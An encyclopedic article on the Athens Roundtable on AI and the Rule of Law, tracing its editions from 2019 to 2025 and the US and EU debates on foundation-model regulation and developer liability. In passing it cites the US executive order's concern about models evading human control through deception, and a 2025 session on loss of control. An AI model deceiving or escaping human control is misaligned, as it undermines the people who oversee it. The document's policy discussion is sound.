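# The Fifth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law (Washington, D.C., 2023)

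## How a forum on AI in the courts came to foundation models, 2019 to November 2023

The Fifth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law was a public conference on the regulation of artificial intelligence, held on 30 November and 1 December 2023 in the Jack Morton Auditorium of the George Washington University in Washington, D.C. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, organised it. The conference focused on foundation models, the large AI models that one company trains and many others build into their products, and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. OpenAI had released ChatGPT exactly a year before the conference opened, and lawmakers in Washington and Brussels were still working out what rules such systems needed. Five members of the US Congress spoke, according to the host university's report, GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law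 Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023).

The Roundtable began in 2019 as a gathering of some 80 people who wanted to know whether the legal profession could trust AI tools. UNESCO's *AI and the Rule of Law* (2022), the leaflet for a course that came out of the series, describes the rule of law as a principle of governance under which everyone, including the state, answers to laws that are public, that bind all equally and that independent judges apply. AI raises two problems for that principle, and the forum's name covers both. Courts and law firms use AI and may use it badly, and somebody has to make sure the companies that build and sell it follow the law. The Roundtable started with the first problem and had largely moved to the second by the time it reached Washington.

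### The first four editions

The first meeting took place at a resort in Lagonissi, outside Athens, under the auspices of Prokopios Pavlopoulos, then president of Greece. According to the programme in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2019), guests arrived for a dinner on 20 September 2019 and met over the next two days. The first working session covered current uses of AI in legal systems and legal practice. Participants then reviewed the ethical principles that the EU, the OECD, the engineers' association IEEE and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice had each drawn up, and asked how legal systems should adopt AI under those principles, or avoid adopting it. Three smaller groups discussed evidence and certification, policy, and education.

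Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) reported that the event drew more than 80 participants. Their concerns were whether AI tools in legal settings work as intended and whether the people who operate them are competent to do so. The Jain Family Institute, a research institute that sent two of its staff, gave a similar account in *AI and the rule of law*. It said participants discussed the common ground among various ethical principles and the need to teach people about AI and the law.

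Sources differ slightly on who founded the series. The programme for the fourth edition lists two co-founders, The Future Society and ELONtech, the European Law Observatory on New Technologies. Two accounts of the 2020 edition add a third, the standards arm of IEEE, while The Future Society's press release for the 2023 meeting lists only The Future Society. ELONtech is a group of lawyers and researchers who study how law and new technology affect each other. Its inaugural event was scheduled for 2 June 2018, according to a notice in European Business Review (2018), and its co-founder Mantalena Kaili later sat on the Roundtable's steering committee.

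The second edition was held online, based in New York, on 16 and 17 November 2020. *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021) put attendance at more than 700. Kritikos wrote the article for STOA, the European Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology, which co-hosted the event with UNESCO and others, so the article's account of consensus among the speakers is not independent. Greece's new president, Katerina Sakellaropoulou, had taken over as patron and remained in that role for the next two editions.

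Lawyers were still a large part of the intended audience in 2020. In *The Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020), another co-host, NYU School of Law, offered them continuing education credit and recommended a session on legal ethics. AEA-EAL's *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020), from a lawyers' association whose member attended, mentions discussion of online dispute resolution. According to Kritikos, bias in legal and judicial settings came up on almost every panel, and speakers objected to the use of opaque algorithms with no clear chain of accountability in decisions about people's legal affairs. But the agenda had started to broaden. Speakers called for an international agreement on AI weapons, and STOA's chair, the Greek member of the European Parliament Eva Kaili, wanted a European legal framework for AI similar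 to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The third edition, held online on 6 and 7 December 2021, included a panel called "EU AI Act and Beyond". The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was then a draft. The Council of Europe (2021), again a co-host, listed the other subjects as civil liability, regulatory compliance, privacy and consumer protection, and the training of judges. The first three were covered in breakout sessions, including one devoted to liability for harm caused by AI. NYU School of Law's *2021 Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2021) recommended these sessions to company legal departments and compliance officers as well as to judges.

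The fourth edition opened on 1 December 2022 at the European Parliament in Brussels, with a livestream, and continued online only the next day. The Parliament co-hosted it with UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, IEEE, the law firm Cravath and Amazon Web Services. The European Commission's invitation, *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2022), listed four themes, none of them specific to courts: trustworthy adoption of AI, enforcement of AI laws, implementation of international agreements, and measurement.

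The timetable shows the change even more clearly. The organisers gave 55 minutes each to a panel on making the AI Act enforceable and a panel on "future-proofing" AI governance. They gave the judges' perspective 15 minutes, in a conversation with a federal judge from Brazil and a High Court judge from Tanzania near the end of the second day. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic was due to speak on the future-proofing panel. Two of its three set questions were how the law should treat general-purpose AI systems and how to divide responsibility along the value chain, meaning the line of firms from the one that builds a model to the one that sells a product containing it. ChatGPT had been released only the day before, so the organisers had taken up the subject of the 2023 meeting before ChatGPT made it famous.

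The organisers also claimed more than 3,600 participants from 120 countries before the fourth edition, and over 4,000 after it. About 80 people attended the first meeting and 700 the second, so most of that total would have to come from the online edition of 2021, unless the organisers counted more people at those meetings than the reporters did.

### A course for judges and two manifestos

Between meetings, the series also produced work on both AI in the courts and law for AI. Its online course was about AI in the courts. UNESCO and The Future Society launched it at the Roundtable on 6 December 2021, and it began on 14 March 2022 with six modules over six weeks, in seven languages, as Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI* reported. It covered online courts, algorithmic bias in judicial decisions and the place of human rights. UNESCO's leaflet expressly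 excluded AI's effect on substantive law, the part of law that sets people's rights and duties. The course has since reached more than 5,900 judges and other justice officials in 142 countries, according to the European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. UNESCO has continued this work, and on 27 April 2026 it launched a newer course for judges with the University of Oxford, as CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026) announced.

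On 14 June 2021, a group of scholars and officials backed by the Roundtable, including the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, published a manifesto. The Transatlantic Reflection Group's *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021) argued that a few dominant technology companies had escaped independent oversight. One of its seventeen requests to American and European lawmakers was to limit "corporations' ability to escape liability for their AI systems". A second manifesto followed in Rome on 10 October 2022. John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduced its ten recommendations, which were more concrete. They included a transatlantic observatory for AI incidents, to help hold developers and deployers to account, and sanctions on companies and executives that break the law.

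In its 2021 manifesto, the group recommended technology-neutral laws, written in open language without buzzwords, because such laws stay useful as products change. Two years later, the Roundtable devoted a whole edition to foundation models. That focus sits awkwardly with the earlier advice, but there was a reason for it beyond fashion: the way these models reach the public.

### Why foundation models are hard for product law

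A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. The two overlap heavily. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion fit either description. Both are among the references in *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), a primer from NAIAC, the US government's advisory committee on AI. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by compensating the person harmed.

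Suppose a developer sells access to a single language model. A hospital supplier builds it into a tool that summarises patients' notes, a bank uses it to answer customers, and a recruitment firm has it rank job applicants. Under laws written product by product, different regulators assess these tools, each asking whether the tool is safe and fair for its intended purpose. But the underlying model has no single intended purpose, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The three deployers know how they use the model, but they did not choose its training data and often cannot inspect it. If the model tends to invent facts, the fault can appear in all three products, and each regulator may encounter it without having authority over its source. When a patient or an applicant is harmed, the deployer can blame the model, while the developer can blame how the deployer used it.

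Existing law still applies in such a case, so the bank owes its customers what it owed them before. The US executive order of October 2023 reaffirmed that using AI does not excuse organisations from their legal obligations. The gap in the law mostly concerns the developer.

The same order contains one attempt to reach that far. In the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its drafters defined a "dual-use foundation model" by several properties together. The model must

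- have broad training data and generally learn by self-supervision, that is, from the data itself without people labelling it
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts
- apply across a wide range of contexts
- perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

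The order's examples of such a task include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has fitted safeguards against those uses, so the test is what the model could do, regardless of the product it ends up in. The test is also narrow, because a smaller model that misleads bank customers would fall outside it. The liability question would be unchanged.

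### The policy calendar of autumn 2023

The Future Society announced the Washington meeting on 13 November 2023 in *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), which described a year when several governments were acting on AI at the same time. China had already introduced rules specifically for generative AI. The EU was finishing the AI Act's "trilogue", the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the member states' governments and the European Commission settle the final text of a law.

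President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The Future Society's release dated it to November, perhaps because the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 1 November.

That same day, the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most capable models. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should lead the testing of new models before release, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In their statement on testing, they added that deployers and users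 are also responsible for safe use. The statement was a political understanding, and some participants already thought that such voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

The US Senate, meanwhile, was still gathering advice. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", the first on 13 September (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). The sixth, on 8 November, dealt with privacy and liability (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). The last two, on "doomsday scenarios" and national security, took place on 6 December, five days after the Roundtable closed. The senators heard 165 guests and excluded the public and the press. The exclusion drew much criticism, though one guest told Lazzaro (2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*) that it had made for better discussion. One of Schumer's three colleagues,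 Mike Rounds of South Dakota, had been on the programme of the Roundtable's Brussels edition with a recorded speech.

Anyone could register to attend the Roundtable in person or online, subject to a waiting list for seats. George Washington University's event notice, *Athens Roundtable* (2023), attributed the choice of subject to the concentration of power in large technology companies, the danger that they would capture their regulators, and threats to democracy and to reliable information. *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), a notice from the university's science policy institute, IISTP, promised discussion of safety assessments, security measures and regulation "from development to deployment", and of how countries might coordinate under commercial and geopolitical pressure. Neither notice mentioned judges using AI. The Future Society's release did mention courts,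 but as the place where "pivotal cases" about the technology awaited decision.

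## The two days in Washington: partners, speakers, sessions and publications

The conference ran from 10 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. on both days, according to George Washington University's media advisory *GW Hosts The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023). Homo Digitalis (2023), a Greek digital rights group that co-hosted the meeting, said registration was free and people outside Washington could take part through Zoom Events. IISTP promised both in-person and online participants a chance to interact with the speakers.

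The event was held in the Jack Morton Auditorium, at 805 21st Street NW, according to the university's own pages. Two co-hosts, Homo Digitalis and the research institute TRAILS, named the same hall, and none of the three mentions a session or side meeting at the Capitol. Some descriptions place the event at the US Congress, probably because five sitting members of Congress were among the speakers.

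### The partners

The Future Society listed eleven co-hosts when it announced the meeting:

- two research institutes with ties to the university: IISTP, which belongs to its Elliott School of International Affairs, and TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which the university co-leads
- three international organisations: UNESCO, the OECD and the World Bank
- the engineers' association IEEE
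- two civil society groups: Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy
- two law firms: Paul, Weiss and Arnold & Porter
- one philanthropic funder: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

The meeting also had a formal patron, the Greek embassy in Washington. The president of Greece had held that role in earlier years. GW Today reported "more than a dozen co-sponsors" but named only twelve, these eleven and the embassy.

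The university provided the hall, and its president, Ellen Granberg, gave introductory remarks on the first day. Pamela Norris, the vice provost for research, welcomed participants on the second. Several of the university's academics sat on panels. TRAILS is a $20 million institute backed by the National Science Foundation and the federal standards agency NIST. Its *Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable* announced two of the institute's principal investigators, Tom Goldstein and David Broniatowski, as speakers.

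Much less is recorded about the other partners. Homo Digitalis publicised the event, as did IEEE's American arm in IEEE-USA's *The Athens Roundtable* (2023). The McGovern Foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, was an announced speaker. The foundation makes grants, so it may well have paid for part of the meeting, but none of the published accounts gives a budget or a donor's share. The World Bank, the OECD, UNESCO, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the law firms are named in those accounts, but no contribution from them is described. The partner list is therefore decent evidence of who was willing to be associated with the meeting, but it only weakly indicates who shaped it.

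The partner list no longer included the European Parliament, the Council of Europe or Amazon Web Services, which had all been on it for the Brussels edition a year earlier. No other technology company replaced Amazon Web Services. The hosts gave corporate concentration and regulatory capture among their reasons for holding the event, but neither The Future Society nor the university said whether they had deliberately kept companies off the list. GW Today reported that the speakers still included people from Google and elsewhere in industry.

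### Announced and confirmed speakers

The Future Society's announcement of 13 November named fourteen speakers and said there would be others. The fourteen included Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Yvette Clarke. Two more worked for US agencies, Elham Tabassi at NIST and Keith Sonderling as a commissioner at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work.

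The speakers included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology; Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act; and Neema Lugangira, a member of the Tanzanian parliament.

The scientists included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising large language models. The announcement also named Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who runs public tests of AI systems; Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face; the community organiser Tawana Petty; and Dhar.

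An announcement shows only who had agreed to come. The best evidence of who attended is GW Today's report of 5 December, which confirms the attendance of surprisingly few of the fourteen people announced.

| Group | Announced before the meeting | Named by GW Today afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Blumenthal, Clarke | Blumenthal, Clarke, Sara Jacobs, Amy Klobuchar, Brian Schatz |
| US agencies | Sonderling, Tabassi | none |
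| Other governments and international bodies | Gill, Lugangira, Tudorache | none by name |
| Researchers, civil society and industry | Bengio, Chowdhury, Dhar, Marcus, Petty, Solaiman, Zeng | none by name |
| The university and TRAILS | Broniatowski, Goldstein | Susan Ariel Aaronson, Alyssa Ayres, Broniatowski, Granberg, Norris, Rebekah Tromble |

Of the original fourteen speakers, GW Today, the university's news service, names only Blumenthal and Clarke. The other twelve may still have attended, because the article names the politicians and the university's own people but describes the remaining speakers by type: representatives of the governments of Tanzania and the Czech Republic, of the European Union and of the United Nations, along with people from industry and research. Gill fits the UN description and Tudorache the EU one. Lugangira fits the Tanzanian one less well, since she was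 a member of parliament and the article refers to the government. In each case, the article could be referring to someone else.

The article also shows that the programme grew after the announcement, at least on the congressional side. Klobuchar, Schatz and Jacobs were not among the fourteen.

### What the sessions covered

Homo Digitalis listed the subjects as international collaboration, measurement and evaluation, and "regulatory compliance and law enforcement". The last phrase most likely means enforcing the law on AI companies, not police use of AI, because enforcement of AI laws had been a theme in Brussels. All three subjects carried over from the Brussels programme. The organisers kept most of their agenda but applied it to a narrower range of technology.

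The three subjects depend on each other. A legislature can require that a foundation model be safe before release, but the rule has little effect until someone can measure safety in a way that developers and regulators both accept. Regulators then need the power to demand the results and act on them. If only one country does this, a developer may be able to release the model elsewhere first. Because of this last difficulty, IISTP's notice listed coordination between countries as a topic for discussion, along with "institutional innovation" and the protection of fundamental rights.

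The panellists' remarks on these subjects are much harder to establish. GW Today gave most of its space to the members of Congress, who called for federal rules on AI that both parties could support. It otherwise quoted only the university's two administrators. Granberg spoke about the university's habit of applying its research to policy. Norris said that AI could raise productivity and spur innovation, and warned against neglecting questions of governance "in our haste to realize these gains". GW Today reported that Aaronson, Broniatowski, Tromble and Ayres took part in "panels and conversations", but not which ones or what positions they took.

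GW Today also reported no disagreements. There were probably some over the two days, since the programme included legislators, company representatives and critics of the industry, but a host's news article is unlikely to cover them.

The university published one other account, the Elliott School of International Affairs' *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023), but it does not help on this point. It said that participants examined safety and security concerns, the spread of generative AI in consumer products, the power of large technology companies, geopolitical shifts and the need for international coordination. IISTP had advertised the meeting in almost the same words, so the passage is good evidence of what the organisers planned to discuss but not of how the discussion went. Much of the rest matches GW Today's text, so the two accounts should not count as independent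 sources.

The Elliott School pointed readers to full recordings of the event, with one playlist for each day. These are the primary record of the sessions and would settle most questions about who spoke and who disagreed with whom. Neither university account gives an attendance figure for the auditorium or Zoom, or mentions a written report with recommendations. Both accounts date from the first week of December 2023, too early to reflect any report The Future Society published later.

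### Paris, December 2024

The sixth edition was a one-day meeting in Paris on accountability, meaning who answers for an AI system's effects and how others can hold them responsible. In *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance*, Iliadis (2024) invited the public to follow the whole day by livestream. The OECD and UNESCO were partners again, now alongside French institutions such as Sciences Po and the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy.

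The Paris meeting was also an official step towards the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025 as a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The organisers presented the results of a global consultation meant to inform the summit's planning. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, whose staff member Vanja Skoric attended, wrote in a post that more than 100 participants were there to propose concrete objectives and deliverables for the summit. Speakers in Washington had a public platform at a busy moment in AI policy, and those in Paris were also expected to contribute proposals to a government process two months away.

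### London, December 2025

The seventh edition took place on 4 December 2025, again with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) put attendance at 140. The evening before, the Cooperative AI Foundation hosted the speakers at a reception at the House of Lords, according to its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025).

The organisers claimed thousands of participants for the first four editions together, but that total included large online audiences, whereas the figures for Paris and London seem to count invited participants. The difference therefore does not show that the forum had shrunk, though it does suggest that the organisers had come to care more about who attended.

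The morning consisted of panels on how the most advanced AI is likely to develop, how far national policies agree, and geopolitics. In the afternoon, participants moved into two closed sessions, one on "red lines" and the other on serious AI incidents.

A red line, in this debate, is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would prohibit outright. Participants considered several groups of risks that might call for one:

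- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- lethal autonomous weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- AI systems in autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- large-scale manipulation and psychological exploitation.

The Future Society's separate summary of that session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), also has sections on children's safety, which it treats together with manipulation, and on loss of control. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

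The session on incidents covered ways to learn from failures. Participants discussed common reporting formats, secure information sharing, early warnings, and policies for preventing major accidents. They also wanted incident data to reach the regulators who could act on it.

The Future Society presented bans and incident reporting as parts of one system. If governments agreed that no AI system may attack a power grid on its own initiative, the ban would be of little use if nobody heard about the times a system came close to doing so. A shared reporting scheme would supply that information. It could also reveal a kind of failure that no existing ban covers, which would be grounds for drafting a new one.

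Agreement in London was probably somewhat less complete than the published highlights suggest. The highlights are the organiser's synthesis of a discussion on topics it had chosen. They attribute ideas to "participants" as a group and mention no vote or joint statement. The organiser, The Future Society, had spent much of 2025 campaigning on these subjects. It co-presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September and helped to run an OECD expert workshop on AI incidents in November, and the London agenda grew out of both, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Readers can check accounts of the Washington meeting against its recordings, but the London sessions were closed and only the summaries are available.

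The view of new institutions had shifted noticeably since 2023, when the Washington programme included the question of what they could contribute to international coordination. The London highlights favoured strengthening existing multilateral forums over relying mainly on new ones, and gave "middle power" countries a particular role in building bridges between regions. They also stated that no jurisdiction could deal with these risks alone, which was close to what the organisers had said two years before.

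Four people in the 2023 announcement were also on the London speaker list: Gill, Dhar, Tabassi and Lugangira. By then Tabassi was at the Brookings Institution and Lugangira chaired a network of African parliamentarians on internet governance. The newcomers included Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission's AI Office and Marcus Gaul of NATO. The highlights name no member of the US Congress, but the speakers did include Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's AI safety law, SB 53. The clearest link to the courts, where the series had begun, was Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, whom the organisers had announced as a speaker.

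There was no sign of an eighth edition in the news by early December 2026, the time of year when the Roundtable usually meets. This is only weak evidence that the series has stopped, because most public information about earlier editions came from their hosts and partners, not the press.

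## What speakers proposed on regulation and liability, and what has become of it

The published record of the lawmakers' remarks is a handful of quotations in GW Today from Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The article does not quote the two House members, Yvette Clarke of New York and Sara Jacobs of California, so their remarks are available only in the recordings. All five lawmakers were Democrats, but they called for bipartisan action, and each of the three senators had at least one Republican partner on a main proposal.

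Blumenthal compared AI with social media. He said that in the 2010s Congress could have protected consumers' privacy and stopped companies from amassing power, but "Congress failed", and the result was monopolies with a disproportionate hold on the economy. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't help much in choosing which rules to adopt. It also omits that social media companies also benefited from a law Congress passed in 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post.

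Schatz asked for "basic, common sense, future-proof principles" to guide developers and protect consumers. Klobuchar was most concerned with misinformation and fraud, and GW Today listed the effect of deepfakes on elections among the dangers already visible. Deepfakes are AI-made video, audio or images that show people doing or saying things they never did or said.

GW Today mixed these remarks with background on the senators' bills, so it is unclear how much of the legislation they described on stage. The article does not mention Blumenthal's plan to license AI developers or quote anyone on who should pay when AI causes an injury. Those proposals come from documents the senators published elsewhere.

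### The 2023 proposals and their fate

Schatz introduced a labelling bill in July 2023 with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023) would have required every generative AI system to mark its output, including text, with a notice that users could not easily remove. Images, video and sound would also have carried hidden data naming the tool and the time of creation. Developers would have had to prohibit customers by contract from removing the labels, and to end access for any who did. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have enforced these rules.

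The bill did not become law, as Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* noted. Schatz introduced a new version, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, on 24 June 2026 with the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Mark Warner, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The new version drops the duty to label text and leaves that problem to a working group. It adds a requirement that online platforms display the labels and leave them intact. Among private parties, only AI providers and platforms harmed by tampering with labels could sue under the bill, so a viewer deceived by an unlabelled video could not.

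GW Today also credited Schatz with a bill for a federal commission on AI, and compared it to the law that brought radio and television under regulation in the 1930s. The bill it most likely meant, the National AI Commission Act, would have created a panel of advisers rather than a regulator. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House in June 2023, and his office said in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) that Schatz would introduce a Senate version. According to the text in *National AI Commission Act* (2023), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, each party would have appointed ten of the twenty members. They would have had about a year to recommend a binding system of regulation, including any new agency it needed.

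LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows no progress after the House sent the bill to its science committee the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In 2026 Jacobs and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a narrower commission on AI's effects on the economy, as MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI* (2026) reported. It would examine work, education and competitiveness, and make policy recommendations in two reports to Congress.

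Klobuchar's main bill got further. It would prohibit people and political committees from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money (The Lobby News, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2025). The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar then chaired, approved the first version in May 2024 along with two of her other election bills (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, 2024), but the full Senate never passed it. She reintroduced it on 31 March 2025 with two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, and two Democrats (U.S. Senate, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2025). It went back to the Rules Committee, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no later action.

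Free speech is the main legal obstacle. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a comparable California law on that ground. States have nevertheless moved faster than Congress, and about 30 have laws on deceptive AI campaign material, according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). The bill in that report, from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, is narrower than Klobuchar's. It would extend an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns to AI-generated content.

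Blumenthal's plan was the most ambitious of the three senators' plans and the least developed as legislation. He and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published it as a one-page framework in September 2023. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before release, manage their risks, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit industry influence over its staff. The framework also called for people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies responsible.

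Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* shows him still setting out the framework's principles at a hearing in September 2024. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) lists the framework as never enacted. Part of the difficulty is that a licensing law needs precise definitions, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted about the plan. The one-page framework uses the word "sophisticated", which is too vague to tell a company whether it needs a licence.

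None of these proposals appeared to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills still pending then will lapse too.

### One injury, two companies

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, gave senators an example of the liability problem in which a company fine-tunes another firm's model (trains it further for its own purposes) and sells the result as a medical chatbot. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, either company might be responsible. Search Engine Journal reported Surman's statement, which drew on Mozilla's work on the EU AI Act, where Mozilla had found it hard to assign fault along the value chain.

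Suppose the deployer is a pharmacy chain. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks its chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot says yes. But the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. She wants compensation from the pharmacy and the developer of the model.

In the United States, she would probably begin by claiming **negligence**, meaning that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Her case against the pharmacy is fairly strong, because pharmacies know about drug interactions and this one chose to let a chatbot answer questions about them. Her case against the developer is harder to make. The developer never dealt with her, and its terms of use may prohibit medical advice. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that careful developers test for this sort of error, and that such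 testing would have prevented her injury. There is little settled practice for judging the developer's conduct, and it can also argue that the pharmacy's fine-tuning introduced the mistake.

**Product liability** could spare her part of that work. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, although in many states a claim about faulty design still depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available. But she first has to show that a product injured her. American courts have long distinguished products from information, and bad advice from a chatbot looks rather like information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, in a case brought by two people who became severely ill after relying on it.

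A more recent ruling helps her somewhat. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The customer would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot had no check for dangerous drug combinations than to object to the sentence it produced. But the ruling came at an early stage of one case and does not bind other courts.

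The companies might then invoke Section 230, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The defence would be strong if the chatbot had merely displayed another user's post about ibuprofen. Here the system composed the answer itself, and the statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. The companies could reply that the model only rearranges material from its training data and responds to the customer's prompt. That argument seems weak, and the statute's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said that the law does not cover generative AI. But courts had barely addressed the question in 2023.

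Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a short bill in June 2023 to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. In December, about two weeks after the Roundtable, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but the Texas Republican Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

Their framework would have removed the Section 230 defence and let the customer sue the developer if its model caused "cognizable harms" (those a court can recognise). It would not have settled her case, because the one-page document left open whether she had to prove carelessness, what would count as proof of cause, and how the two companies should split any damages. The licensing rules might have helped her more than the right to sue, because they would have required the developer to keep test results and report earlier incidents, which she could have used as evidence.

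### Whether the developer should pay

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they can often fix a fault most cheaply. If a model makes the same mistake about warfarin in fifty products, one correction by the developer protects the users of all fifty. Deployers may also be too small to pay for a serious injury. Surman made a related point to senators, that it matters who can best mitigate a harm as well as where it began. These arguments don't excuse the pharmacy, which knew it was serving patients. If the developer always paid, deployers would have less reason to test their own products.

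Critics object that cause is very hard to prove. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and the pharmacy's instructions, its fine-tuning and the customer's wording all affect the result. Developers could end up paying for other people's errors. But the companies hold most of the evidence, so a customer who bears the whole burden of proof may lose a good case because she can't examine the system. Courts can order companies to disclose their records, and legislators can let judges presume a causal link unless the company disproves it.

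Open models are a harder case. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor its use, correct every copy or stop others from removing its safeguards. Making the developer liable for everything that follows might end open release. A reasonable compromise is to hold the developer responsible for defects present at release and the modifier for what it changed, though the two may be hard to tell apart.

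*Oversight of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, warned that the framework's right to sue could produce a "spate" of lawsuits. Large developers can absorb legal costs that would ruin a start-up, and a licensing scheme would add to that advantage. Insurance and lighter duties for small firms would reduce the problem but not remove it. Exempting those firms from liability would leave injured customers to bear the cost.

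### European law after the meeting

No known document credits the Washington meeting with influencing any of the laws that followed. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, a week after the Roundtable closed, but they had been working on its rules for general-purpose models for months, so the timing alone is not evidence of influence.

Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the final text, Regulation 2024/1689, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell deployers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice gives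 the details. The code calls for "state of the art" safety, and The Future Society has argued that this should refer to a process that outside experts keep advancing.

The pharmacy in the example would benefit from the documentation. The Act would give the injured customer no right to compensation, although a breach of it might help her show fault under national law.

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people like her. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

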